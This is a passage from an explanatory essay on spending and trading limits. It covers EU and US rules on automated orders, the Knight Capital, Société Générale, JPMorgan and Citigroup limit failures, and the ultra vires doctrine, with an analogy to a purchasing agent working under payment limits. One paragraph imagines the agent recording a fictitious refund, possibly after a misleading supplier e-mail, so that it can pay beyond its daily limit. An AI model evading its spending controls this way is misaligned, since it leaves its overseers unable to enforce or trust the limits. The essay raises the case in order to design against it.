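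A soft block has a lower threshold and alerts the trader and the monitoring staff before the order goes out. The trader may override it, but ESMA recommends that this should take some effort, such as retyping the order details. That seems sensible, because people soon learn to dismiss a warning that takes only one click. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the monitoring staff, since a series of warnings may reveal a problem that a single warning does not.

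Splitting is a particular problem in trading because firms routinely divide a large *parent order* into small *child orders* to get a better price. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent order and to each child order, and to check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent. This is the same remedy as tying every invoice to the employee's original request.

### The law on automated orders

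In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, in 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or give customers access to one. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires them to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
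- orders with an unsuitable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- orders that break rules which the firm has to satisfy before it places them, or that come from someone barred from trading the security.

The firm must also restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved, and immediately report completed trades to its surveillance staff. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

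These controls must be under the firm's "direct and exclusive control". A customer that trades through a broker therefore cannot set the broker's financial limits, even if its own controls are excellent. The rule allows one exception. A broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer run certain regulatory checks if the customer knows more about the people placing the orders, but the broker remains responsible for those checks.

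The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading. A firm must automatically block or cancel orders outside set price ranges and block orders that are unusually large by value or volume. It must cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. It must also block orders that could breach its own risk limits, and orders from traders it knows lack permission to trade the instrument. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

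The firm must count each order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order, without waiting for the trade to happen. The purchasing agent's daily limit needs to work the same way. If the payment system counted only payments that had cleared, the agent could send ten payments of £5,000 before any of them counted towards the limit.

RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. If a firm gives clients direct access to a market, every client order must pass through the firm's own checks, and only the firm may change the limits.

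While a firm is sending orders, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must also monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds. ESMA says the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders. It also considers an IT department unsuitable as the independent monitor because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. But ESMA wants traders to take part in setting the limits, alongside risk and compliance staff, because traders know the market.

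Neither law sets the amounts. A firm could technically comply with a rule by setting a threshold so high that no order ever reached it, so supervisors also have to examine how the firm chose the number. Under RTS 6, a firm must take account of its capital, its experience and how long it has been trading with algorithms. ESMA adds that some firms now use AI to produce signals for their conventional trading algorithms, often with no human involved, and it expects them to allow for this when they design their checks. It also says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component.

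### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's order router, the program that sent orders to exchanges, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

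The router contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The function split parent orders into child orders, and a counter stopped it when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the router's eight servers. When customers' orders reached that server the next week, they activated the old function, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. Like the token in the PocketOS case, the old code left a system able to do something that nobody had decided it should do.

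In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others. Its gross position was therefore about $6.65 billion, but its net position was only about $350 million, which was less than the $460 million-plus it lost.

Knight had a $2 million gross limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool produced no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the staff watching it had to remember them. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where it came from.

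Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that a simple check by a second technician could have caught the missed server. A capital threshold that automatically stopped new orders would have protected Knight better, because it would have worked whatever the cause of the fault and whether or not anyone read the e-mails.

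Knight also had no procedures for handling such an incident. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

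## How trading limits failed at three banks

Knight Capital's limit failed because nobody had connected it to anything that could stop an order. At three larger banks, staff checked positions against the limits or a computer blocked orders that exceeded them, but the limits failed anyway. A trader at Société Générale falsified the figures that his desk's limit depended on. Managers at JPMorgan Chase received reports of hundreds of breaches and let the trading continue. A trader at Citigroup clicked past a list of 711 warnings.

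### Société Générale: false entries

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, describes the work Jérôme Kerviel was permitted to do. He quoted prices for turbo warrants, which are options that end early if the price of a share or index crosses a set level. When a client bought one, the bank bought the underlying shares or index to offset the risk. From July 2007 he also bought competitors' turbo warrants that looked mispriced and offset them with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price set now. Neither activity required a large bet on the direction of the market, and his whole desk of eight people had to keep its net position within €125 million.

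Kerviel began hiding such bets in 2005, with a share position of about €10 million. By 31 October 2007 he had bet €30 billion on a fall in share indices. He closed that position in November, and between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a €49 billion bet on a rise, roughly 390 times the desk's limit. The bank discovered it on 20 January and spent the next three days selling it at a loss of €6.4 billion. After subtracting the €1.5 billion of profit he had made and hidden in 2007, the bank put its total loss at €4.9 billion.

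The head of the desk checked the net position against the limit, and the inspectors thought he did this part of his job satisfactorily. The check failed because Kerviel could enter trades in the system that supplied the figure, and he used fictitious trades to offset his real positions. The inspectors found 947 of these fictitious trades.

He also had to hide his profits, since a balanced position should not produce large ones. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. Neither trade took place, but together they created a false loss of €22.7 million. In January 2008 an accounting adjustment of almost €1.5 billion hid his profits for 2007.

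A fictitious trade has no counterparty to confirm it, so Kerviel had to delete each one before anybody asked for confirmation. He gave many of them a start date weeks ahead, because banks confirmed such trades only a few days before they took effect. He recorded others as deals with a subsidiary, because the bank and the subsidiary compared records only once a month. When a check approached, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one.

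The bank had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, on trades with a delayed start, or on positions with a high *nominal value* (their full size before offsetting). The inspectors thought such controls would probably have exposed him. By January 2008 the bank had drafted, but not circulated, an update to the trading handbook that would have required daily checks of gross as well as net positions.

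### Why staff accepted his explanations

The existing controls produced many warnings. Société Générale's inspectors counted 74 alerts, which they defined as e-mail exchanges that involved control staff and revealed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. Some accounts give 75 because an interim report in February 2008 included an alert that the inspectors later excluded. The 39 directly linked alerts are the best measure of missed opportunities, because the inspectors believed that investigating them further could have uncovered the fraud.

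Most of the staff who handled the alerts followed their procedures, which required them to clear up discrepancies but didn't require them to check whether the trader, Kerviel, was telling the truth. Cancelling a false trade made the discrepancy disappear, so it looked like a solution. Kerviel also varied his methods, so he seldom had to explain himself to the same people twice, and he backed up his answers with seven forged emails. The risk department was used to mistakes in recording trades and assumed that they also explained his anomalies.

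Some of Kerviel's explanations reached the control staff through his trading assistant, who worked for a separate department and so seemed independent. The inspectors suspected the assistant of collusion but left that question to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

In October 2007 the risk department reported by e-mail that the desk had exceeded its €125 million limit by €10 million. It had done so because Kerviel had not offset a group of real share positions. He answered the e-mail himself, and his manager did not investigate. At the time, Kerviel was hiding a position in index futures worth tens of billions of euros.

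For two and a half months in early 2007 the desk had no head, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main portfolio. The new head had no specific knowledge of trading and did not use the tools that would have shown him each trader's deals. Kerviel's earnings also gave his managers reason to look closely. He declared €43 million for 2007, 59% of the desk's total, and attributed €25 million of it to trading in competitors' warrants, which the inspectors calculated had earned him about €3 million. His manager did not react when the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about his trading in November and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, made within two hours.

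The fraud came to light because Kerviel could not alter one set of figures. On 7 January 2008, eight of his false trades appeared as a very large exposure to a single counterparty. One of the employees who questioned him later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the staff closed the case the next day. But the accounts department had received a copy of the data on 8 January, and when it calculated the bank's capital requirements a week later, the trades were still in that copy. Its staff kept asking questions, and Kerviel produced more forged documents. On 19 January, the bank contacted a supposed counterparty and learned that the deal did not exist.

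### What Kerviel's superiors knew

Kerviel admitted making false entries but said his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The bank's inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither the size of his positions nor how he hid them. They did find that his former manager had tolerated smaller bets that Kerviel opened and closed within a day, although these were not part of his job. The bank had an obvious interest in finding that his superiors were unaware, and the inspectors could not question the former manager, who had left.

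A Paris criminal court rejected Kerviel's defence in 2010, convicted him and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld the judgment in 2012. In 2014 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, confirmed the conviction but set aside the damages because the appeal court had not considered the bank's own faults. The Versailles court of appeal then held in 2016 that serious failings in the bank's controls had contributed to the loss, and reduced the damages to €1 million. An employment tribunal found that same year that the bank had known about the fictitious trades, but an appeal court reversed its decision in 2018.

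Poor supervision therefore reduced what the bank could recover, but it did not make Kerviel's trades authorised. The tolerance of his smaller bets should still worry an employer that wants to rely on a limit. The inspectors found no formal record of how large those bets could be, so Kerviel had a written limit on the desk's net position and an unwritten understanding that some unauthorised trading was acceptable.

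### JPMorgan Chase: tolerated breaches

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The positions were so large that traders at other firms nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion in 2012.

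The risk at JPMorgan was much easier to see than at Société Générale. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. For weeks, its exposure was more than 11 times one sensitivity limit, which capped the loss from a small change in the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay.

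Managers often responded to breaches by raising the limit, disputing the measure or letting the breach continue, although they could have ordered the traders to reduce the positions. In January 2012 the office's trading took the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase. At the end of the month the office started using a new VaR model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach even though the portfolio continued to grow.

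Rearranging the VaR formula for a single position gives the largest position, V, that a limit L allows:

V = L ÷ (z × σ)

Halving σ, the estimated volatility, therefore doubles V. With σ at 1.5%, the trader with the €400,000 limit may hold up to about €11.4 million of shares. If a new model puts σ at 0.75%, the same limit allows about €22.9 million. If the shares keep moving as much as before, the true VaR of the larger position is about €800,000, but the daily report will show €400,000 and no breach.

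JPMorgan's model was more complicated, but the bank's own task force reported in 2013 that it contained an error with a very similar effect. A spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The bank returned to the old model in May 2012. It later reduced its reported income for the first quarter because it no longer trusted the values the traders had put on their positions.

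A new model can give a lower reading without any manipulation, because the old one may have overstated the risk. But the Chief Investment Office had developed the new model itself and wanted it approved quickly while the office was in breach of its limit. A bank can guard against manipulation by running both models on the same portfolio before it switches. If the new model halves the reading, the bank should halve the limit too, unless someone with the authority to take more risk decides to do so.

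### Citigroup: overridden warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

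Two British regulators investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives these figures for what happened to the order:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the order | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits cancel part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejects a few more | 7 | $7 billion |
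| An algorithm receives the rest, to sell during the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspend orders during the selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still active when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount. A broad index of European shares briefly fell by more than 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

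The trader had checked the order's value before sending it, but the price feed for that field was not working, so the software used a default price of minus one. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings concerned hard limits and the rest soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the full list. A second box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

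One of the soft limits was designed to catch this mistake by producing a warning whenever the total value of an order exceeded $100 million. But without the price feed, the warning could not display the total, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find it.

The hard limits stopped more than half of the order by value. But they applied to each share separately, and the value limit was $2 billion per share, about 34 times the value of the whole order the trader had meant to place. The desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and in 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have blocked the entire order. Within two weeks of the incident, the London subsidiary adopted the same limit on total value and reduced its limit for each share to $250 million.

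Staff monitoring the orders did not stop them either. The team that normally watched the trading system was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later. The trader had noticed the mistake on a separate screen showing the desk's overall position.

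The FCA fined the subsidiary £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018, and Citigroup's own staff had found similar weaknesses. In November 2020 a trader had closed the same kind of warning box during a smaller incident, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with data and prices. People tend to take less notice of a warning that often appears when little is wrong. Internal auditors reported that year that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate.

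People at Citigroup also changed limits without proper review. In another system, derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, not knowing that they needed approval. They raised it 31 times. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the desk that handled electronic orders relaxed a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the incident two years later. At 5%, the control would have stopped some of the mistaken sales.

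### Who controlled the measure and the limit

| | Société Générale | JPMorgan Chase | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the measurement? | The trader, through false entries | The office taking the risk, which developed the new model | Software, but its price feed had failed |
| Who could raise or override the limit? | The risk department could raise it, but the trader did not need to ask | Senior managers, including the chief executive | The trader could override soft limits but not hard ones |
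| What happened after a breach? | Staff made sure the reading returned to normal, often without checking the cause | Managers often raised the limit or accepted the excess | The computer cancelled orders over a hard limit, and the trader decided about the rest |

The remedy for one of these failures would not necessarily have prevented the others. A hard limit on the net position would not have stopped Kerviel, because his false entries kept the reported position small. Société Générale needed to check his trades against records he could not alter, such as a counterparty's. JPMorgan already knew about its breaches, so more alerts would have made little difference. It needed a rule that its Chief Investment Office must reduce its positions unless someone independent of the office approved a higher limit for a stated period. At Citigroup, a hard limit on the total value of an order would have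 been enough.

A soft limit also gives traders more authority than it may appear to. A trader who can override a $100 million limit without anyone else's approval has, in practice, authority to place larger orders, up to the next limit that the trader cannot override. The bank may intend this, since traders sometimes need to act quickly, but it should then set the hard limit as carefully as if the soft one did not exist.

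The company with the purchasing agent could easily repeat Kerviel's case on a small scale. Suppose its payment system subtracts refunds from the £20,000 daily total, and the agent can record a refund as soon as it expects one. After paying out £20,000, the agent could record a £15,000 refund that never arrives, by mistake or because a supplier's e-mail misled it, and then pay out another £15,000. The system would still show the agent within its limit. The company can prevent this by counting a refund only when its bank confirms that the money has arrived.

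### How often limits work

These cases cannot show how often trading limits fail. They are well known because the losses were huge and investigators published detailed reports. Estimating a failure rate would also require knowing how many dangerous trades the limits blocked or deterred, and such successes seldom lead to an inquiry. At Citigroup, hard limits stopped $248 billion of mistaken orders in one morning, and few people would have heard about it if the limits had stopped the rest.

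Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Whether Kerviel's 74 alerts should have stood out depends partly on how many alerts comparable traders generated. After the fraud, Société Générale's inspectors examined 315 other employees whose trading showed possible warning signs, and concluded that none had used his methods. This is some evidence that the fraud was unusual at the bank, though a search for known methods could miss someone using a new one.

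The investigators' claims about what would have prevented each loss vary in strength. A $4 billion hard limit on the total would have blocked a $444 billion order, if the software could calculate the total without the missing price feed. It is harder to know what would have stopped Kerviel, because he chose his methods to get around the checks he knew about. If the bank had monitored cancelled trades, it might have caught him in 2007, or he might have found another way to hide his positions.

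Routine tests give a more representative picture of how well limits and other controls work. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 31 controls in the part of the business where the mistaken order later occurred and rated 61% of them effective.

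## Acts beyond an institution's legal powers

The *ultra vires* doctrine (Latin for "beyond the powers") covers acts that an institution has no legal power to do. Such an act is void, a nullity in Hart's sense, however senior the people who approved it and however competently they carried it out. If the act is a contract, neither side can enforce it. Jérôme Kerviel's trades at Société Générale were not *ultra vires*. Nobody had given him permission to bet €49 billion on share indices, but the bank had the legal power to buy futures, so the sellers could hold it to the contracts and it had to bear the loss on his real trades.

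### A carriage maker and a Belgian railway

The Companies Act 1862 required the founders of a British company to register a memorandum stating its *objects*, the kinds of business it existed to carry on. The objects of the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company included making, selling and hiring out railway carriages. The company agreed to finance a railway from Antwerp to Tournai, which a contractor named Riche and his brother would build. It later backed out, and when Riche sued, it argued that it had never had the power to make the contract.

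Mr Justice Blackburn thought a corporation could make any contract unless Parliament had taken that power away, and he saw no sign that it had. In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed. It held that a company formed under the Act had only the powers that its objects gave it, so the railway contract was void.

In a passage that legalguide.ie's *Powers* reproduces, Lord Cairns said that the shareholders could not have ratified the contract, even with "the unanimous assent of the whole corporation". Ratification has to come from someone who could have approved the act beforehand. A US agency can ratify an unauthorised order for a drain because it has the power to buy drains. Ashbury's shareholders could not have authorised the railway in advance, because the Act did not let them rewrite the company's objects.

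*From Ultra Vires to Agency*, a 1986 article in the Malaya Law Review, explains that limited objects were meant to protect creditors as well as investors by stopping companies from wasting their assets on unauthorised activities. A bank that had lent money to a carriage maker might reasonably object to the company taking on a Belgian railway, even if every shareholder wanted one.

Courts held that a company also has the powers reasonably incidental to its objects (*From Ultra Vires to Agency*). A carriage maker can rent a workshop and borrow money to buy timber, even if its memorandum mentions neither.

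### Lack of power and abuse of power

Lawyers call the limit in *Ashbury* a limit on the company's *capacity*, meaning its legal power rather than its capability. A company with the money and engineers to build a railway may still lack the capacity to contract for one.

Over the following century, some judges also used "ultra vires" for acts that a company had the power to do but that its directors did for a bad reason. In *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel* (1986), the Court of Appeal separated these acts from acts beyond a company's powers. The Shenkman family controlled both Rolled Steel and a company called SSS. Rolled Steel owed SSS about £400,000, and SSS owed about £860,000 to Colvilles, which British Steel had taken over. In 1969 Colvilles lent Rolled Steel £401,448, which Rolled Steel used to repay SSS. SSS used the money to reduce its debt to Colvilles, and Rolled Steel then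 guaranteed the rest of that debt, roughly £460,000.

The guarantee did not benefit Rolled Steel, but it helped Mr Shenkman, a director who had personally guaranteed what SSS owed. Rolled Steel's rules required him to declare this interest before the board voted, and British Steel knew that he had not done so.

The trial judge held that the guarantee was ultra vires. The Court of Appeal agreed that British Steel could not enforce it, but for a different reason. Rolled Steel's memorandum allowed it to give guarantees, so the guarantee was within its capacity, and the directors had abused a power that the company really had. Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson reserved "ultra vires" for what a company "cannot do at all", as opposed to what it cannot properly do. The difference has practical consequences:

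| | Beyond the company's capacity | Abuse of a power the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the contract | Void | Enforceable by an outsider who did not know of the abuse |
| Does it matter what the outsider knew? | No | Yes |
| Can all the shareholders together ratify it? | No | Yes |
| Example | Ashbury's railway contract | Rolled Steel's guarantee |

British Steel lost because of what it knew. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* criticised the decision because a power such as giving guarantees can serve any purpose, so a limit that ignores purpose restrains very little. That is true, but if a guarantee's validity depended on the directors' purpose, nobody could safely accept one, since an outsider can read a company's memorandum but has no way to know what its directors intend.

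### Hammersmith's swaps

*Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) was Britain's most expensive ultra vires case. In the House of Lords, Lord Templeman explained that a council, although elected, is not sovereign and can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorised. By March 1989 the council owed £390 million, which it had borrowed lawfully, largely for capital projects. It had also entered into many interest rate swaps.

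In a simple swap, two parties agree to pay each other interest on the same sum, which neither lends to the other. One pays a fixed rate and the other pays the market rate. Suppose a council receives a fixed 10% and pays the market rate on £10 million for a year. It gains £200,000 if the market rate is 8% and loses £500,000 if it is 15%.

The council made 592 such deals and related transactions, most between April 1987 and February 1989. The imaginary sums totalled £6 billion, against council expenditure of £85.7 million (Ariyo, 2024, *The ‘Hedging or Speculation’ Question in Determining the Capacity of Public Bodies*). Interest rates rose from about 8% to 15%. If the council had been on the losing side of even half of the £6 billion, each percentage point of that rise would have cost it about £30 million a year.

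In 1988 a new employee at Goldman Sachs noticed the size of the council's position and telephoned the Audit Commission, which appointed councils' auditors. The elected councillors did not know what their finance department was doing. The commission found that 137 councils had used swaps, mostly on a modest scale, and asked two barristers whether this was lawful. One thought all the swaps were void, while the other thought a council could use them to reduce the risk on its own borrowing, but not to speculate.

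The district auditor, Tony Hazell, took the council to court. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the council was arguing that its own contracts were unlawful, and the banks were defending them. But the banks conceded that the swaps made between April 1987 and July 1988 were unlawful.

The legality of the swaps depended on section 111 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets a council do anything that facilitates its functions or is "conducive or incidental to" them. Two judges in the Divisional Court held in 1989 that no swap met this test. The Court of Appeal held in 1990 that speculative swaps were void, but that a council could use swaps to manage the interest on its debts and to limit its losses on earlier swaps.

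In January 1991 the Lords held that every swap was void. Lord Templeman accepted that borrowing was one of the council's functions, but said that the test had to take account of the limits Parliament had placed on borrowing. The 1972 Act regulated in detail why and how councils could borrow, so they had no implied power to make swaps. The banks could not rely on "debt management" either. According to the summary of the ruling in Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, that phrase described prudent and lawful conduct and was not itself a function. A swap matched to a loan also left the interest on the loan unchanged, so Lord Templeman regarded it as another bet on interest rates.

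This last step is the weakest. A council with a variable-rate loan can use a swap to fix what it pays overall, and Lord Templeman himself said that most users of the swap market want to remove uncertainty. The Court of Appeal's distinction would have allowed these swaps while ruling out Hammersmith's bets. But courts would have had to examine each swap and the debt behind it, and the Lords thought the distinction was poorly defined.

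### Getting the money back

A void contract creates no duty to make further payments, but the banks and councils had already paid each other large sums. To recover this money, they had to rely on *restitution*, the law on returning benefits that someone has no legal ground to keep. By October 1991, 203 swap cases were in progress, involving 42 banks, usually as claimants, and 62 councils, usually as defendants. The banks eventually wrote off an estimated £600 million.

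The best-known case, *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), concerned another London council. Some swaps began with a large payment to the council, and the House of Lords explained that this attracted councils because it let them raise money outside the government's controls on their finances. Islington received £2.5 million in this way, had repaid part of it when the payments stopped, and had to return the rest. The Lords allowed the bank simple but not compound interest, because the council had not held the money on trust.

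Kleinwort Benson, a British bank, went further and claimed back money paid under swaps that both sides had performed in full. It had made the swaps with four councils between 1982 and 1985 and had paid the councils £811,208. After the Hammersmith ruling, it recovered the £388,114 it had paid within the usual six-year limit for bringing a claim. In *Kleinwort Benson Ltd. v. Lincoln City Council et al* (1998), it asked the House of Lords for the remaining £423,094.

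The councils argued that the bank had received everything it bargained for, so a refund would be a windfall. The Lords voted three to two to let the claim proceed. They abolished the rule against recovering money paid under a mistake of law, and held that the six-year period for claiming ran from when the bank discovered its mistake or could reasonably have done so. The limit on councils' powers, which was meant to protect local taxpayers, thus helped a bank reclaim money from councils that had profited from their swaps.

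### Why company law gave the doctrine up

In company law, drafters had made the doctrine largely useless long before Parliament acted. After *Ashbury*, they began to fill a company's objects with every business they could think of. Courts responded by treating one object as the main one and the rest as subordinate to it. Drafters then added a clause declaring each object independent, and in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords accepted such a clause. By then the objects of a well-advised company excluded almost nothing, so they gave shareholders and creditors little protection. But the doctrine could still harm a supplier who had dealt honestly with a company whose lawyers had left the relevant business out of its objects.

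Section 39 of the *Companies Act 2006* now provides that nothing in a company's constitution can make its acts invalid for lack of capacity. A new company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* explain that any such restriction limits the directors' powers and that the directors have a duty to respect it. Section 40 protects outsiders who deal with the company in good faith from these limits. Shareholders can still ask a court to stop a forbidden act, unless the company is already legally obliged to carry it out. Directors who go ahead with a forbidden act may be liable.

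If Ashbury made its railway contract today, the contract would probably bind the company, and the directors would be accountable to the company for making it. In Hohfeld's terms, Parliament left the company with the power to make such a contract but did not give its directors the privilege of using that power.

Charities are an exception. An outsider who knows that a company is a charity can rely on these protections only if they paid full value and did not know that the act was forbidden. Donors cannot sell their donations as shareholders can sell their shares, which may justify the stricter rule.

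### Why it survives for public bodies

Similar reasoning applies to councils, because local taxpayers cannot easily withdraw their money either. There is also a constitutional reason. If a council could bind itself to contracts that Parliament had not authorised, it could enlarge its own powers by signing them.

In *Credit Suisse v Allerdale*, the Court of Appeal applied the doctrine strictly to a council that had guaranteed a loan for a leisure complex with a swimming pool and time-share flats. Lord Justice Neill, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, saw "no room for a judicial discretion" to uphold such a contract. The Law Gazette reported that bankers and brokers were predicting the end of private investment in public projects. Parliament responded with the Local Government (Contracts) Act 1997, which lets a council certify that it has the power to make certain contracts. The other party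 can then generally rely on the certificate.

English courts have since faced the same problem with foreign public bodies, because many derivatives contracts are governed by English law. The law of the body's home country determines whether it had the power to make the contract, and the law governing the contract determines what follows if it did not. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that two Norwegian municipalities had lacked the power to make "swaps" with the bank Depfa that were really loans. It ordered them to repay the money, although they had invested it and lost much of it. They refused, and under Norwegian law the bank could not seize their assets. Before making the contracts, Depfa had consulted a respected law firm, which wrongly advised it that the municipalities had the power.

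Courts and tribunals can disagree even about the same body. In 2008 Sri Lanka's state-owned Ceylon Petroleum Corporation refused to pay three banks after a fall in oil prices caused it losses on its derivatives. Ariyo reports that Standard Chartered won in the Court of Appeal and Deutsche Bank won before one arbitral tribunal, but Citibank lost before another, which held that the corporation had no capacity to make the contracts.

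Many of these disputes depend on whether a public body was *hedging* (reducing a risk it already had) or speculating. Braithwaite (2018), in *Thirty years of ultra vires*, sees a contradiction between the English courts' concern for markets and the harshness of the ultra vires doctrine. She would prefer that courts not use labels as uncertain as hedging and speculation to decide capacity. Ariyo defends the distinction, provided courts ask whether the transaction objectively reduced risk and ignore what the body intended. In 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld Venice's swaps, which a lower court had treated as forbidden speculation. It found that the swaps matched the city's debt and were hedges.

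Ariyo's test is better than one based on intention, because a bank can at least examine the transaction. But the bank may not know about the body's other debts or its contracts with other banks, and without that information it cannot tell whether a swap reduces risk. Ariyo responds that banks should investigate more carefully and charge for the risk that remains.

### What English councils can do now

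The Localism Act 2011 gives English councils a *general power of competence*, which lets them do anything an individual generally may do, within limits set by statute. This reverses the starting point in the Hammersmith case, but lawyers disagree about whether the power covers swaps. Waller and Dorling, in *Interest rate swaps*, discuss a swap that Plymouth City Council used to fix the cost of its variable-rate borrowing. They think there are sound arguments that a council can do this for a proper purpose. The chief executive of CIPFA, the professional body for public finance, said Plymouth had acted outside its powers.

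Waller and Dorling add that banks' lawyers usually want even companies to show an express power to make swaps, although the law now presumes that a company's objects are unrestricted. The Hammersmith ruling has made banks careful, as its defenders would hope, but it has probably also prevented some sensible hedging.

### Voidness as a way of holding a boundary

Treating contracts beyond an institution's legal powers as void discourages staff from making them and gives counterparties a reason to check those powers. The counterparties' checks are useful when people inside the institution don't check. Hammersmith's councillors knew nothing about the swaps, but Goldman Sachs could see the contracts it had made with the council.

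Giving people a reason to check an institution's legal powers achieves little if the limits are hard to find. In the Islington case, the Lords recalled that people in the early 1980s assumed councils had the power to make swaps. When the Audit Commission asked, its barristers disagreed, and Depfa's lawyers later got the answer wrong. A bank can afford lawyers and spread the risk over many contracts, but a small builder working for a council usually cannot.

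Someone innocent has to bear the loss in such cases, and local taxpayers knew no more than the banks about what Hammersmith was doing. Treating the contracts as void put much of the loss on the banks and favoured the council that had gambled most, while more cautious councils lost a useful way of reducing their risks. Parliament had made a different choice for ordinary loans. On the day of the ruling, the government stated that a lender need not ask whether a council has the power to borrow, and is entitled to repayment (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA*, 1991).

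Courts developed these rules for companies and public bodies, so any lesson for software is an inference. A payment system that rejects the £12,000 invoice has much the same effect as a rule that makes a transaction void, but it acts immediately, whereas the councils that dealt with Kleinwort Benson learned years later that their swaps were void. But if the agent has already ordered the goods and the supplier has delivered them, rejecting the invoice moves the loss to a supplier who may never have seen the limit. The company should therefore apply the £5,000 limit when the agent places an order, as well as when it pays.

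*Rolled Steel* also suggests which limits to build into the system. A computer can check an order's amount and supplier, but it cannot reliably tell whether the team leader who asked for the desk chairs intends to take them home. An order placed for that purpose would still be within the agent's limits, so the company would have to pay the supplier and take the matter up with the team leader.

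## When an agent exceeds its authority, who is bound

When a company's buyer places an order above the buyer's limit, the company nearly always has the legal power to make the purchase, but the buyer lacks permission to make it. The *law of agency* decides whether the order binds the company anyway. US courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the rules. English law reaches mostly similar results through decided cases.

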